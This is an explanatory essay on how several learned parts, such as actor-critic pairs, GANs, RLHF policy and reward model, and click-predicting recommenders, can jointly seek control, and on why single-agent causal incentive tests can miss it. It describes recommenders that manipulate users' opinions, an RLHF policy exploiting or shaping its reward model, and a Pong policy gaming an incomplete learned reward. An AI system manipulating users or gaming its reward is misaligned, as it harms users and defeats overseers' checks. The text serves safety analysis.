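# Control-seeking behaviour from interacting learned parts in AI training systems

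## Training systems with several learned parts, and what control-seeking means in them

A machine-learning system learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a measure of error, called its objective. The textbook case has one model and one objective, but many working systems contain several learned parts, each with its own parameters and objective. The output of one part serves as the input or training signal of another. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, describe such systems as hybrids in which every model has a private objective. They point out that ordinary training methods often oscillate or collapse on these systems because the methods assume a single objective.

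One way to check whether an AI system will manipulate something, such as its users' opinions, is to work out what its objective rewards it for influencing. When a system has several objectives, this check may miss influence that its parts exert jointly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) raises the more general concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has alone.

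### The actor-critic puzzle

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on a reward signal. Actor-critic methods split the system into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses a one-step version. The actor picks an action A, the action changes the state S, and the state determines the reward R. The critic supplies a list of predictions Q, one for each action. The actor's utility is Q(A), the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Q(A))², which is highest when the prediction equals the reward.

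The actor's utility does not include reward, and the critic scores no better for correctly predicting a high reward than for correctly predicting a low one. Yet the trained pair moves the world towards high-reward states. As Jørgensen and colleagues put it, neither part maximises reward, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

For example, suppose there are two levers. The left one turns a lamp red and brings a reward of 1, and the right one turns it green and brings a reward of 3. The critic initially predicts 2 for left and 0 for right, so the actor pulls left. The critic's *loss*, the number that training reduces, is the squared error, which for the left lever is (2 − 1)² = 1. A *gradient step* changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step size of 0.1, it moves the prediction for the left lever from 2 to 1.8. If the actor occasionally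 tries the right lever at random, the critic's prediction for that lever rises towards 3, and the actor switches to it. From then on the lamp is green, although neither objective includes the lamp's colour.

In game theory, a *best response* is the choice that does best for one part while the other parts stay fixed. If the critic predicts 1 for the left lever and 3 for the right, the actor's best response is the right lever. An *equilibrium* is a state in which every part is playing a best response to the others. The example has one equilibrium in which the predictions are correct and the actor pulls the right lever, and another in which the critic predicts 1 for left and 0 for right and the actor never experiments. In the second, the critic is exactly right about the only lever in use, the actor has no option that the critic scores higher, and the reward stays at 1 permanently. Pfau and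 Vinyals describe the same problem in real systems, where an actor trained against a wrong critic may never explore enough for the critic to become right. The two objectives alone therefore do not guarantee that the pair will pursue reward, which also depends on exploration.

Tasks with many steps work similarly, except that the critic predicts the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. It learns from records of states, actions, rewards and the states that follow. The puzzle is clearest when the actor learns only from the critic's estimates. In other actor-critic methods, the actor learns from the rewards it obtained and the critic only reduces the noise in them, so the actor's average update is correct even if the critic is poor.

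### Generator and discriminator

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks directly against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into samples, for instance images. The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Their analogy is a team of counterfeiters and the police. The discriminator trains on a mixture of real and generated samples, with the correct label for each. The generator never receives a real sample. It learns only from the gradient that comes back through the discriminator, which indicates how to change a fake so that it passes more easily. One formula covers both parts:

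V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample and E stands for an average. Training changes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. This makes it a zero-sum game, which the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines as one in which the players' losses always add up to zero.

In this game, the discriminator's best response to a fixed generator is to output p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of sample x under the real data and under the generator. If the generator produces an image a third as often as it occurs in the data, the discriminator should output 0.75 for that image. At equilibrium, the two distributions are the same and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every sample.

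The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, the game with real networks lacks the mathematical structure that the classical convergence guarantees require. The parts also do not play full best responses during training. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one discriminator step with one generator step, which keeps the discriminator near its optimum only if the generator changes slowly enough.

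Generative adversarial networks, the standard example of pure conflict, are often not quite zero-sum in practice. Early in training, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that the generator gets almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). This keeps the same fixed point, but the two losses no longer sum to zero.

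Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, traces the idea of one network maximising the error that another minimises to a 1990 design in which a controller earned reward for actions whose effects a second network failed to predict. Schmidhuber adds that actor-critic methods "do not embody explicit minimax games". Pfau and Vinyals agree that the actor and critic usually have complementary losses, rather than a single loss that one minimises and the other maximises. In the lever example, both parts do best when the critic predicts 3 for the right lever and the actor pulls it.

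Pfau and Vinyals explain the conflict between generator and discriminator by treating them as an actor and a critic. The environment randomly shows either the actor's image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. The actor cannot affect this reward, but the critic cannot learn that from examples, so it assigns value to whatever features real images have. When the actor's images move towards those features, the reward does not increase, and the critic lowers the value it assigns to them. On this account, how much two parts conflict depends on what they can influence in the environment as well as on the form of their losses.

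### Policy and reward model

Developers of language models rely on a third arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the modern version for Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side:

- A policy acted in the game, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to raise the reward that a learned reward model predicted.
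- People watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip.
- Supervised learning fitted the reward model to those picks.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one clip to the other. A one-point lead gives a chance of about 73%. The loss is large when the model gave a low chance to the clip the person chose. The policy never trains directly on human judgments, and the reward model receives only behaviour that the policy has produced. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with an actor-critic method, so that system had three learned parts: an actor, a critic and a reward model.

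In the language-model version, the policy writes answers to prompts. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) defines the policy's objective as the average score from the reward model minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The reward model is trained to keep its prediction error low on the answers it trains on. In static RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it. In iterative RLHF, they refit it from time to time on answers from the current policy, so each part keeps changing what the other learns from.

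These two objectives are linked but only sometimes conflict. Where the reward model is accurate, a better answer raises the policy's score without adding to the reward model's error. Where it overrates some kind of answer, the policy gains by producing more of that kind, and the error persists until new human labels correct it. A critic has the same formal relation to its actor but can be corrected more often. It can learn from a reward at every step, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and a frozen reward model gets no corrections at all. This difference is a reason to place the policy and reward model between the other two pairs on a scale of conflict.

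Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the corrections stop by gathering comparisons only at the beginning of training and letting the policy continue to learn. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward and the policy maximised that part. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

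Iterative RLHF can be modelled as a Stackelberg game, in which a *leader* moves first and can allow for the reaction of a *follower*. For example, a shop that sets its price with its rival's likely reply in mind is a leader. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, which plays a best response to the policy's answers. This description fits best when the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates. The order is partly a modelling choice, since other researchers have reversed it. However, the usual training methods do not make the policy behave as a leader, because they treat the reward model as fixed while they update the policy.

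### A counterfactual test for control-seeking

In the toy example, pulling a lever changes the colour of the lamp. Suppose it also makes a click. The trained pair influences both the colour and the click every time, but only its influence on the colour helps explain why the pair behaves as it does. *Control-seeking* means influence of this kind, where the influence on a variable serves some objective and would change, after retraining, if it worked differently.

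The definition rests on a test from Kenton and colleagues, which changes how the variable responds to the system's actions, lets the system learn again, and checks whether its behaviour is different. If the wires are swapped so that the left lever turns the lamp green, the retrained pair will pull the left lever. If the click is replaced with a hum, the pair will pull the same lever as before. The lamp therefore passes the test, and the click is a side effect. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could, but its influence is incidental because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

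Their main example also separates means from ends. A mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares. It can try to go left or right, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If the cheese is moved mostly to the left and the mouse has time to learn, it will go left. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that controlling its position was only a means to getting the cheese. The control-seeking that worries safety researchers is often instrumental in the same way.

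When a system has several learned parts, the tester must also choose which ones to retrain. Suppose the actor and critic have settled on the right lever, and the tester then swaps the wires. If only the actor retrains, against the critic's old predictions, it still pulls the right lever. If only the critic retrains, its predictions change but the actor keeps pulling the right lever. If both retrain, with some exploration, the pair moves to the left lever. The tester would therefore see control-seeking over the lamp only by retraining both parts together.

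The test therefore involves retraining, so it often applies to a training process and not to the network that comes out of it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone turned the heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew of the change would have built a different one. A policy with frozen parameters is usually like the existing thermostat, though some networks can adapt while they run, as a language model may do when its prompt describes the change. For an ordinary frozen policy, watching its behaviour is not enough to tell control-seeking from a side effect. Telling them apart requires a second training run, or a good argument about how such a run would end.

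The distinction does not measure how much harm an influence does. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, stress that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and the behaviour may still occur incidentally. A recommender system with no incentive to change people's preferences may change them anyway. They often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed, since people also change their minds because of good arguments, and a system should not discourage that.

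### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Whether control-seeking appears depends on the learning algorithm as well as the objective, and Krueger and colleagues have terms for distinguishing the two. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

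If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. This incentive stays hidden when the learning algorithm is short-sighted and does not account for how its recommendations change the mix of users. Adding an outer loop, a slower process that selects among learners by their results, may reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stays the same. The system may still not pursue it, perhaps because working out which recommendations repel people is too hard, or because another method improves predictions more. Similarly, a policy in iterative RLHF can have an incentive to shape what the reward model learns next, but an update rule that treats the reward model as fixed does not account for this incentive.

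The grades make negative results hard to interpret. If a system never drives users away, the incentive may be hidden from it, or it may have had too little capacity or training, in which case a larger model could behave differently. Krueger and colleagues therefore ran their main tests in environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. Positive results also need careful interpretation, because under Krueger and colleagues' definition a learner pursues an incentive as soon as it performs the behaviour, even if by accident. The counterfactual test also requires that the behaviour would adapt.

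It is unclear when several learned parts together seek control over something that no single part's training rewards it for controlling. It is also unclear whether a safety test designed for a single agent would detect this, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Kenton and colleagues show that such a test finds no incentive in an actor-critic system to influence either the state or the reward when it is applied to a reasonable-looking diagram that treats the critic as the only agent.

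## The single-agent test for control incentives, and two systems it can misjudge

Retraining a system under changed conditions can reveal what it seeks to control, but retraining is expensive, and the system has to exist first. Another test needs only the system's design. The developer draws a causal graph of the system and its environment and looks for a certain kind of path through the variable of concern, such as users' opinions. If there is no such path, a theorem guarantees that the system has no incentive to control that variable.

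The guarantee depends on the graph being accurate. It can fail if the developer draws a learned part as a fixed piece of the environment when training adjusts that part to everything else. This mistake is easy to make with an actor-critic pair, and with a recommender that learns from a model of its users.

### Influence diagrams

An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, chance nodes for events that no agent in the diagram chooses, and utility nodes for the quantities an agent tries to maximise. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and if the second is a decision, the agent observes the first variable before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

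Decision analysts have traditionally used these diagrams to help people make choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once training has optimised it for an objective in a given environment.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A lecturer, whose utility is how well the students do in a test, decides whether to put a lecture online. This affects the test results both directly and through attendance, which also depends on student illness and the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer has also just read the reviews of a recent paper, which have nothing to do with the test.

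The diagram records only which variables affect which. Calculating the best decision also requires the size of each effect and the probability of each chance event. Many different sets of numbers fit the same diagram.

### The path test

The criterion of Everitt and colleagues applies to a diagram with one decision D and a utility U. The diagram admits a control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from D to U through X. X may also be U itself, at the end of the path.

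In the lecture example, attendance and test results pass the single-agent test. Illness affects the results but fails because no path leads to it from the lecturer's decision. The paper reviews fail because the decision does not affect them and they do not affect the results.

A definition of the incentive itself lies behind the criterion. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on X if changing the first copy would change the agent's expected utility. In symbols, this means that under every optimal policy there is some alternative decision d for which

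E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes before deciding, and U(X_d) is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under d while everything else stays as it was.

In the lecture example, suppose attendance is 80% if the lecture is only given in person and 50% if it is also online. The average test score is 40 points, plus half a point for each percentage point of attendance, plus 10 points if students can watch the lecture again. Keeping the lecture offline gives 40 + 40 = 80, and putting it online gives 40 + 25 + 10 = 75, so the lecturer keeps it offline. If attendance fell to 50%, as it would if the lecture were online, but nothing else changed, the score would be 40 + 25 = 65. This differs from 80, so there is a control incentive on attendance. The same calculation for illness leaves the score at 80, because the lecturer's decision does not change who is ill.

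The definition counts losses as well as gains. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) therefore distinguishes control incentives from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, although it proves that the two share a graphical criterion. The definition also excludes things the agent would like to control but cannot. Carey and colleagues point out that, under an older definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

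Everitt and colleagues prove that the path criterion is sound and complete. *Soundness* means that if there is no path, no set of numbers that fits the diagram produces a control incentive. The proof has two cases. If no path leads from D to X, the first copy of the decision cannot change X. If no path leads from X to U, changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no control incentive.

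*Completeness* means that if there is a path, at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram produces an incentive. For example, each variable on the path could copy the one before it, so that the utility equals the decision. A particular system with a path may still have no incentive. If attendance made no difference to test scores unless it fell below 30%, the lecturer would have no reason to control it, despite the path. Completeness guarantees only that no other test could rule out more incentives from the diagram alone.

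A positive result therefore means that an incentive is possible, while a negative result rules one out for every system the diagram correctly describes. Negative results are thus more useful for safety, but also more dangerous if the diagram is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theorem covers a single decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning, for one-off choices repeated in changing contexts, and for choosing a whole policy at once. The criterion uses only the diagram's structure, so it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. The developer must know the causal relationships, although many follow directly from the system's design. The criterion does not count side effects, even if every optimal policy has them. Causal diagrams also "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships", which is a particular problem for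 systems whose parts keep retraining one another.

### Three diagrams of an actor-critic pair

The one-step actor-critic system of Kenton and colleagues has six variables: the action A, the state S, the reward R, the critic's predictions Q, and two utilities, Y = Q(A) for the actor and W = −(R − Y)² for the critic. The diagram has arrows from A to S, from S to R, from A and Q to Y, and from Y and R to W.

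In the lever example, the trained pair has A = right, S = green and R = 3. The critic predicts 1 for the left lever and 3 for the right, so Y = 3 and W = 0.

A developer could plausibly draw this system with the critic as its only agent, because only the critic's utility depends on the real reward. The actor picks whichever action the critic scores highest, so it may look like a mechanical component. In this diagram, Q is the decision, W is the utility, and everything else, including the action A, is a chance node.

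The path test must then start from Q. The only path to the utility is Q → Y → W, so the test gives a control incentive on the prediction and on the critic's own score. The state and the reward also affect W, but no path from Q reaches them, so according to the test, the system has no incentive to influence the colour of the lamp or the reward.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection in a private communication in 2019. Kenton and colleagues report it and agree that the conclusion is wrong, since in any practical sense the system is trying to influence both variables. Christiano described the general case in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer thread, in 2021. In that case, one agent predicts the world and another optimises those predictions about its own actions. Such a system has an incentive to manipulate the world that the formalism does not easily capture. Christiano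 would not rely on the analysis as an assurance of safety, for this reason among others. Ryan Carey, one of the researchers who developed the test, agreed in the thread that it misses many important incentives. Tom Everitt, another of them, replied that incentive concepts for several agents should handle Christiano's example but were still in progress.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the correct diagram has two agents. The arrows stay the same, but A and Q are now both decisions, Y is the actor's utility, and W is the critic's. The single-agent test does not apply here because the theorem covers only diagrams with one decision.

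A developer might try to get around this by testing one part at a time, an option that Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss. This test assumes that every decision except one follows a fixed policy. In the lever example, suppose the critic's predictions stay at 1 and 3. The actor scores 3 for pulling the right lever whatever colour the lamp turns, so it has no control incentive on the lamp. If instead the actor always pulls the right lever, the critic's predictions cannot affect the lamp, so the critic has no control incentive either. Together, though, the two parts reliably turn the lamp green. The post describes the actor as behaving as if it tries to control the state, even though it does not meet the single-agent definition.

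The post's other option is to treat all the decisions as one decision about a joint policy. This works only if there is a single agent. In the two-agent diagram, the actor and the critic have different utilities, so a joint policy has no single quantity to maximise.

Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's predictions and both parts' utilities. This leaves A → S → R, with A as the only decision and R as its utility. The path test now gives a control incentive on both the state and the reward, as expected. Kenton and colleagues do not argue that this simplification is legitimate, but Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is.

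| Diagram | Decisions | Utilities | Result for state and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | Q | W | No control incentive |
| Actor and critic as two agents | A and Q | Y and W | Test does not apply |
| One combined agent | A | R | Control incentive on both |

The number of agents is partly a modelling choice. In the discussion of a post about the work, Kenton expected that leaving out variables would not usually change whether a model contains any agent, but could change how many it contains. A critical comment on the same post argues that the pair is best modelled as a single agent whose decision rule includes the critic's estimates, which fits the coarser diagram. The diagram with the critic alone, by contrast, gives a false answer, but nothing in the diagram itself shows that it is worse than the others.

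### How the pair adapts

To explain what is wrong with the critic-only diagram, Kenton and colleagues add a second node for every variable. The new node stands for the variable's *mechanism*, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The lamp's mechanism is the wiring between the levers and the lamp, and the action's mechanism is the actor's decision rule. An arrow between two mechanisms means that one rule, given time to adapt, changes in response to the other. The result is a *mechanised causal graph*, and the arrows between its mechanisms may form loops.

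In the actor-critic system, an arrow runs from the wiring to the critic's decision rule, because accurate predictions depend on what each lever does. Another runs from the critic's decision rule to the actor's. There is no direct arrow from the wiring to the actor's rule, because changing the wiring does not change the actor's best choice if the critic's predictions stay fixed. The wiring still affects the actor by changing what the critic learns.

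An ordinary influence diagram does not show this route, and drawing the action as a chance node makes the diagram more misleading. The rule for choosing actions changes whenever the critic does, but a chance node suggests that the rule is fixed.

### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

The second system is a content recommender. Everitt and colleagues begin with a version rewarded for actual clicks. The posts it shows influence a user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. Under the path test, the recommender therefore has a control incentive on the user's opinions. This warning is sensible because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, and a recommender could then get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

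They propose removing the incentive by changing the reward. A separately trained model predicts how many clicks the posts would get from the user with their original opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for these predicted clicks. The posts still influence the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward. The test therefore gives no control incentive on the later opinions, because no path runs from the posts through them to the utility. The recommender still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it should continue to show posts that people like.

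Whether this design is safe depends on the data used to train the click predictor. Koen Holtman gives an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of the design. A recommender chooses five posts to suggest one after another, and the user leaves the site if they don't click on one. Users click on a suggested cat post 50% of the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, and after that they click on every panda post.

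Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, so a recommender that maximises actual clicks will show pandas and change people's opinions. But if the click predictor learned from users who each saw only one post, its training data include only the 40% rate for pandas. It therefore predicts 0.66 clicks for the five panda posts, and the recommender shows cats, as its designers intended.

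Suppose instead that the predictor learned from records of whole sessions, including some with several panda posts in a row. It has learned that people who click on one panda post go on to click on the rest, and it correctly predicts 2 clicks for the panda sequence. The recommender shows pandas again. Its influence diagram is the same as before, with no arrow from the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks, but the predictions now reflect the effect of those opinions.

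This recommender also passes the counterfactual test for control-seeking. If panda posts stopped changing people's opinions, a predictor retrained on new session records would predict 0.66 clicks for pandas, and the recommender would switch to cats. In a mechanised graph, one arrow runs from the rule for how users' opinions react to posts to the rule for predicting clicks, and another runs from the prediction rule to the recommender's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that under this reading the system influences the user in a goal-directed way.

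Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They warn that the predictor must not build in changes of opinion caused by earlier posts, and they suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered individually. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's group had a different training procedure in mind, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops further. They object that the diagram looks the same for both procedures, and note that fitting the model to past user data is common in practice.

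Developers may also have practical reasons to prefer the unsafe procedure. Holtman points out that using one post per user would leave much less training data, which may make the recommendations much worse. An individual's past clicks are not enough to build an accurate model of their opinions, so developers have to combine data from many users. That makes it hard to separate the opinions people started with from those they formed after seeing the recommendations.

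Even a correctly trained predictor does not rule out influence. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive sword. The player loses, decides the sword was why, and buys one. A reward based on the player's original opinion of each item removes the control incentive on that opinion. However, the match also teaches the player about the game in general. If this knowledge is correlated with opinions about items, they argue, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating those opinions. The researchers who developed the test agreed in reply that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced. They had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish it more clearly from side effects.

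The click predictor learns how the world responds, as a critic does, and the recommender maximises its predictions, as an actor does. Each system's misleading diagram makes one of the two learners look fixed, the actor in the actor-critic pair and the click predictor in the recommender.

### When the diagram can be trusted

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the recommender case that, in general, an analysis based on the influence diagram alone can be trusted only if every mechanism other than a decision rule stays the same when other mechanisms change. Decision rules may adapt because the analysis already assumes that the agent will do its best under the circumstances.

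The critic-only diagram fails this condition because the action is a chance node in it, even though the rule for choosing actions responds to the critic's rule. The recommender with a predictor fitted to session records also fails, because the rule for predicting clicks responds to how users' opinions change. The coarser actor-critic diagram passes because its only adaptive rule belongs to its one decision, and the wiring and rewards stay the same whatever the actor and critic learn.

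The single-agent test does not apply to the diagram with two agents, even though the diagram meets the condition as written because its only adaptive rules belong to decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues state the condition differently, in a way that also covers this case. They allow the single-decision test only when no other mechanism adapts to the hypothetical change used in the test. If a developer tests the actor alone and imagines a change to the wiring, the critic will adapt, so the test is unreliable.

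Kenton and colleagues think it is often reasonable to assume that a real system meets the condition, because researchers who study causality commonly assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For instance, a law relating altitude to temperature does not change from one country to the next. But they note that this assumption fails when the process that produces the data includes agents, as is likely with data from reinforcement learning agents during training.

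This is a serious restriction for systems with several learned parts. The parameters of each part are a mechanism, and training adjusts them in response to the environment and to the other parts. If the developer draws every learned part as a decision, the diagram has more than one decision and the theorem does not cover it. If the developer draws one part as a chance node, the diagram probably breaks the condition. The remaining option is to merge the parts into a single agent, which requires a separate argument that they behave like one.

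### Finding agents by experiment

A developer who is unsure how to label a diagram can use experiments to decide. The discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues starts with a list of variables and a way to set each variable and mechanism. It takes two nodes at a time, holds the rest fixed, changes one of the two, and draws an arrow to the other if it responds.

The experimenter changes a mechanism by altering a rule in every round of training, so that the learners can adapt to it, and observes the outcome after learning has settled. Changing an ordinary variable means altering its value in a single round after training, when the learners can no longer adapt.

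These arrows do not yet distinguish goals from means. The mouse on the ice, for example, adapts both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese is. The algorithm therefore runs two more checks on each arrow between mechanisms:

1. It disconnects the variable that might be a goal from everything it affects. The arrow from the ice fails this check, because the mouse's position matters only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there is nothing to disconnect and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.
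2. It disconnects the possible decision from everything it affects. If the mouse's choice no longer makes any difference to where it ends up, it stops adapting altogether. This shows that it was adapting because of the consequences of its choice.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it passes both checks. A terminal arrow goes from the mechanism of a utility to the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

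In the lever example, swapping the wires changes the critic's predictions even when the experimenter holds the actor to one lever, so there is an arrow from the wiring to the critic's rule. The arrow is not terminal, because the critic would stop responding if the reward no longer depended on the lamp. If the critic's predictions are held fixed, the actor does not respond to the swap, so there is no arrow from the wiring to the actor's rule.

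The terminal arrows start at the two utilities. If the actor were rewarded with the negative of the critic's prediction, it would switch to the left lever, whether or not that prediction affected anything else. The critic's rule responds in the same way to changes in how its errors are scored. No terminal arrow connects the actor and its utility with the critic and its utility, so the algorithm identifies two agents and rules out the critic-only diagram.

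The algorithm identifies the actor and the critic as agents, but it does not calculate a control incentive for the pair. Their joint influence on the lamp appears only as a chain of arrows from the wiring to the critic's rule and then to the actor's. Kenton and colleagues write that an incentive concept for several agents would have to capture this joint influence, but they do not provide such a concept.

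The results also depend on which variables the experimenter lists. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings a utility. If the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, the algorithm labels the thermometer a decision, and if the experimenter leaves out the correctness of the readings instead, it labels the thermometer a utility. The abstract in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

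Carey raised a related difficulty in the discussion of the 2022 post. Before using the algorithm on a physical system, someone has to decide what counts as a mechanism, and it is unclear whether a spinal reflex, for example, is a policy. Everitt replied that the division between mechanisms and other variables follows naturally when the same game is played repeatedly. In their worked example, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward, and its reward in the first round affects its policy in the second. Omitting the individual results of the first round and merging the rules of both rounds produces an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Carey's difficulty is less pressing for trained AI systems than for animals, because the parameters that training adjusts are an obvious choice of mechanism.

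Another obstacle is the number of experiments the test requires. Kenton estimates that the number of pairs to test grows with the square of the number of variables. The six variables of the actor-critic system and their mechanisms make 12 nodes, or 132 ordered pairs, and testing many of these would require running training until it settles. Developers can skip some experiments because they already know how they built the system. For large models, the procedure is more realistic as a thought experiment, which is how Kenton and colleagues use it in their examples. Everitt thinks the work is valuable mainly for its conceptual clarity, and that it hardly matters whether a practical algorithm exists.

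### What the assumptions exclude

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Another is that an agent with several equally good decision rules always picks among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason. A third is that only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.

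The assumption that each agent plays a best response, whatever the experimenter changes, is harder to meet in practice. Real learners take small gradient steps and may stop too early or lack the capacity to find the best response. If a part fails to adapt, the algorithm will miss an arrow and may label the part a chance node. An experiment on a weak model could therefore give the same false reassurance as a badly drawn diagram.

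The remaining assumption is about how decisions connect to utilities, and Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of system that break it. In the first, several agents share a utility. For example, a robot may help a person achieve a goal that only the person knows, and both are scored on the same outcome. The algorithm finds the right arrows between mechanisms but then assigns all the decisions to one agent.

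In the second kind of system, a part influences its utility only through its decision rule. Suppose one player chooses 0 or 1, and a second player, who cannot see the choice, earns a point for matching it. The first player earns a point whenever the second chooses 1. In any single round, the first player's choice has no effect on its own score. But if it chooses 1 in every round, the second player will learn to choose 1, and the first player will then earn a point each round.

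The algorithm labels the first player's choice and score as chance nodes, so the diagram doesn't show this player as an agent. The algorithm holds the second player's rule fixed while it tests the first, which removes the only way the first player can benefit. The best-response assumption also rules out choosing 1 to train the other player. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility in this way.

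The same gap affects iterative RLHF, in which developers refit the reward model on the policy's answers. An analysis of the policy that holds the reward model fixed would not detect the policy's incentive to shape what the reward model learns next.

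## When two learned parts behave as one agent

Merging an actor and a critic into a single agent makes the path test usable again, but only if the pair behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give a way to prove that it does. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts that behaviour correctly. An actor and a critic can meet this criterion, although they would fail the stricter ones that philosophers of collective action often set, such as requiring members to have a mental model of one another.

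### When a simple causal model is valid

The proof uses *causal abstraction*, a theory about when a simple causal model and a detailed one describe the same system. The simple model is valid if every permitted intervention gives the same result in both models. An intervention is an outside change to the system, such as setting a variable to a chosen value.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a simple model that fails. Blood contains two types of cholesterol, one that harms the heart and one that protects it. Researchers once thought that total cholesterol determined the risk of heart disease, and put patients on diets that changed the total. Suppose one diet adds 10 units of the harmful type and another adds 10 units of the protective type. Both raise the total by 10 but have opposite effects on the heart, so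 a model that contains only the total cannot predict both results. Experiments with different diets did contradict each other.

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe the check as two calculations that must give the same result. The first makes the change in the detailed model, works out the result and translates it into the terms of the simple model. The second translates the change first, then works out the result in the simple model. In their example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the members of each group react in the same way to two advertisements. The simple model keeps the advertisements, each group's vote total and the winner. Both calculations give the same prediction for running an advertisement. But the simple model cannot represent changing one particular person's vote, so it is valid only if the permitted interventions exclude that.

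The list of permitted interventions also determines which variables a modeller can ignore. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can safely drop a variable from a loop-free model if no permitted intervention changes it.

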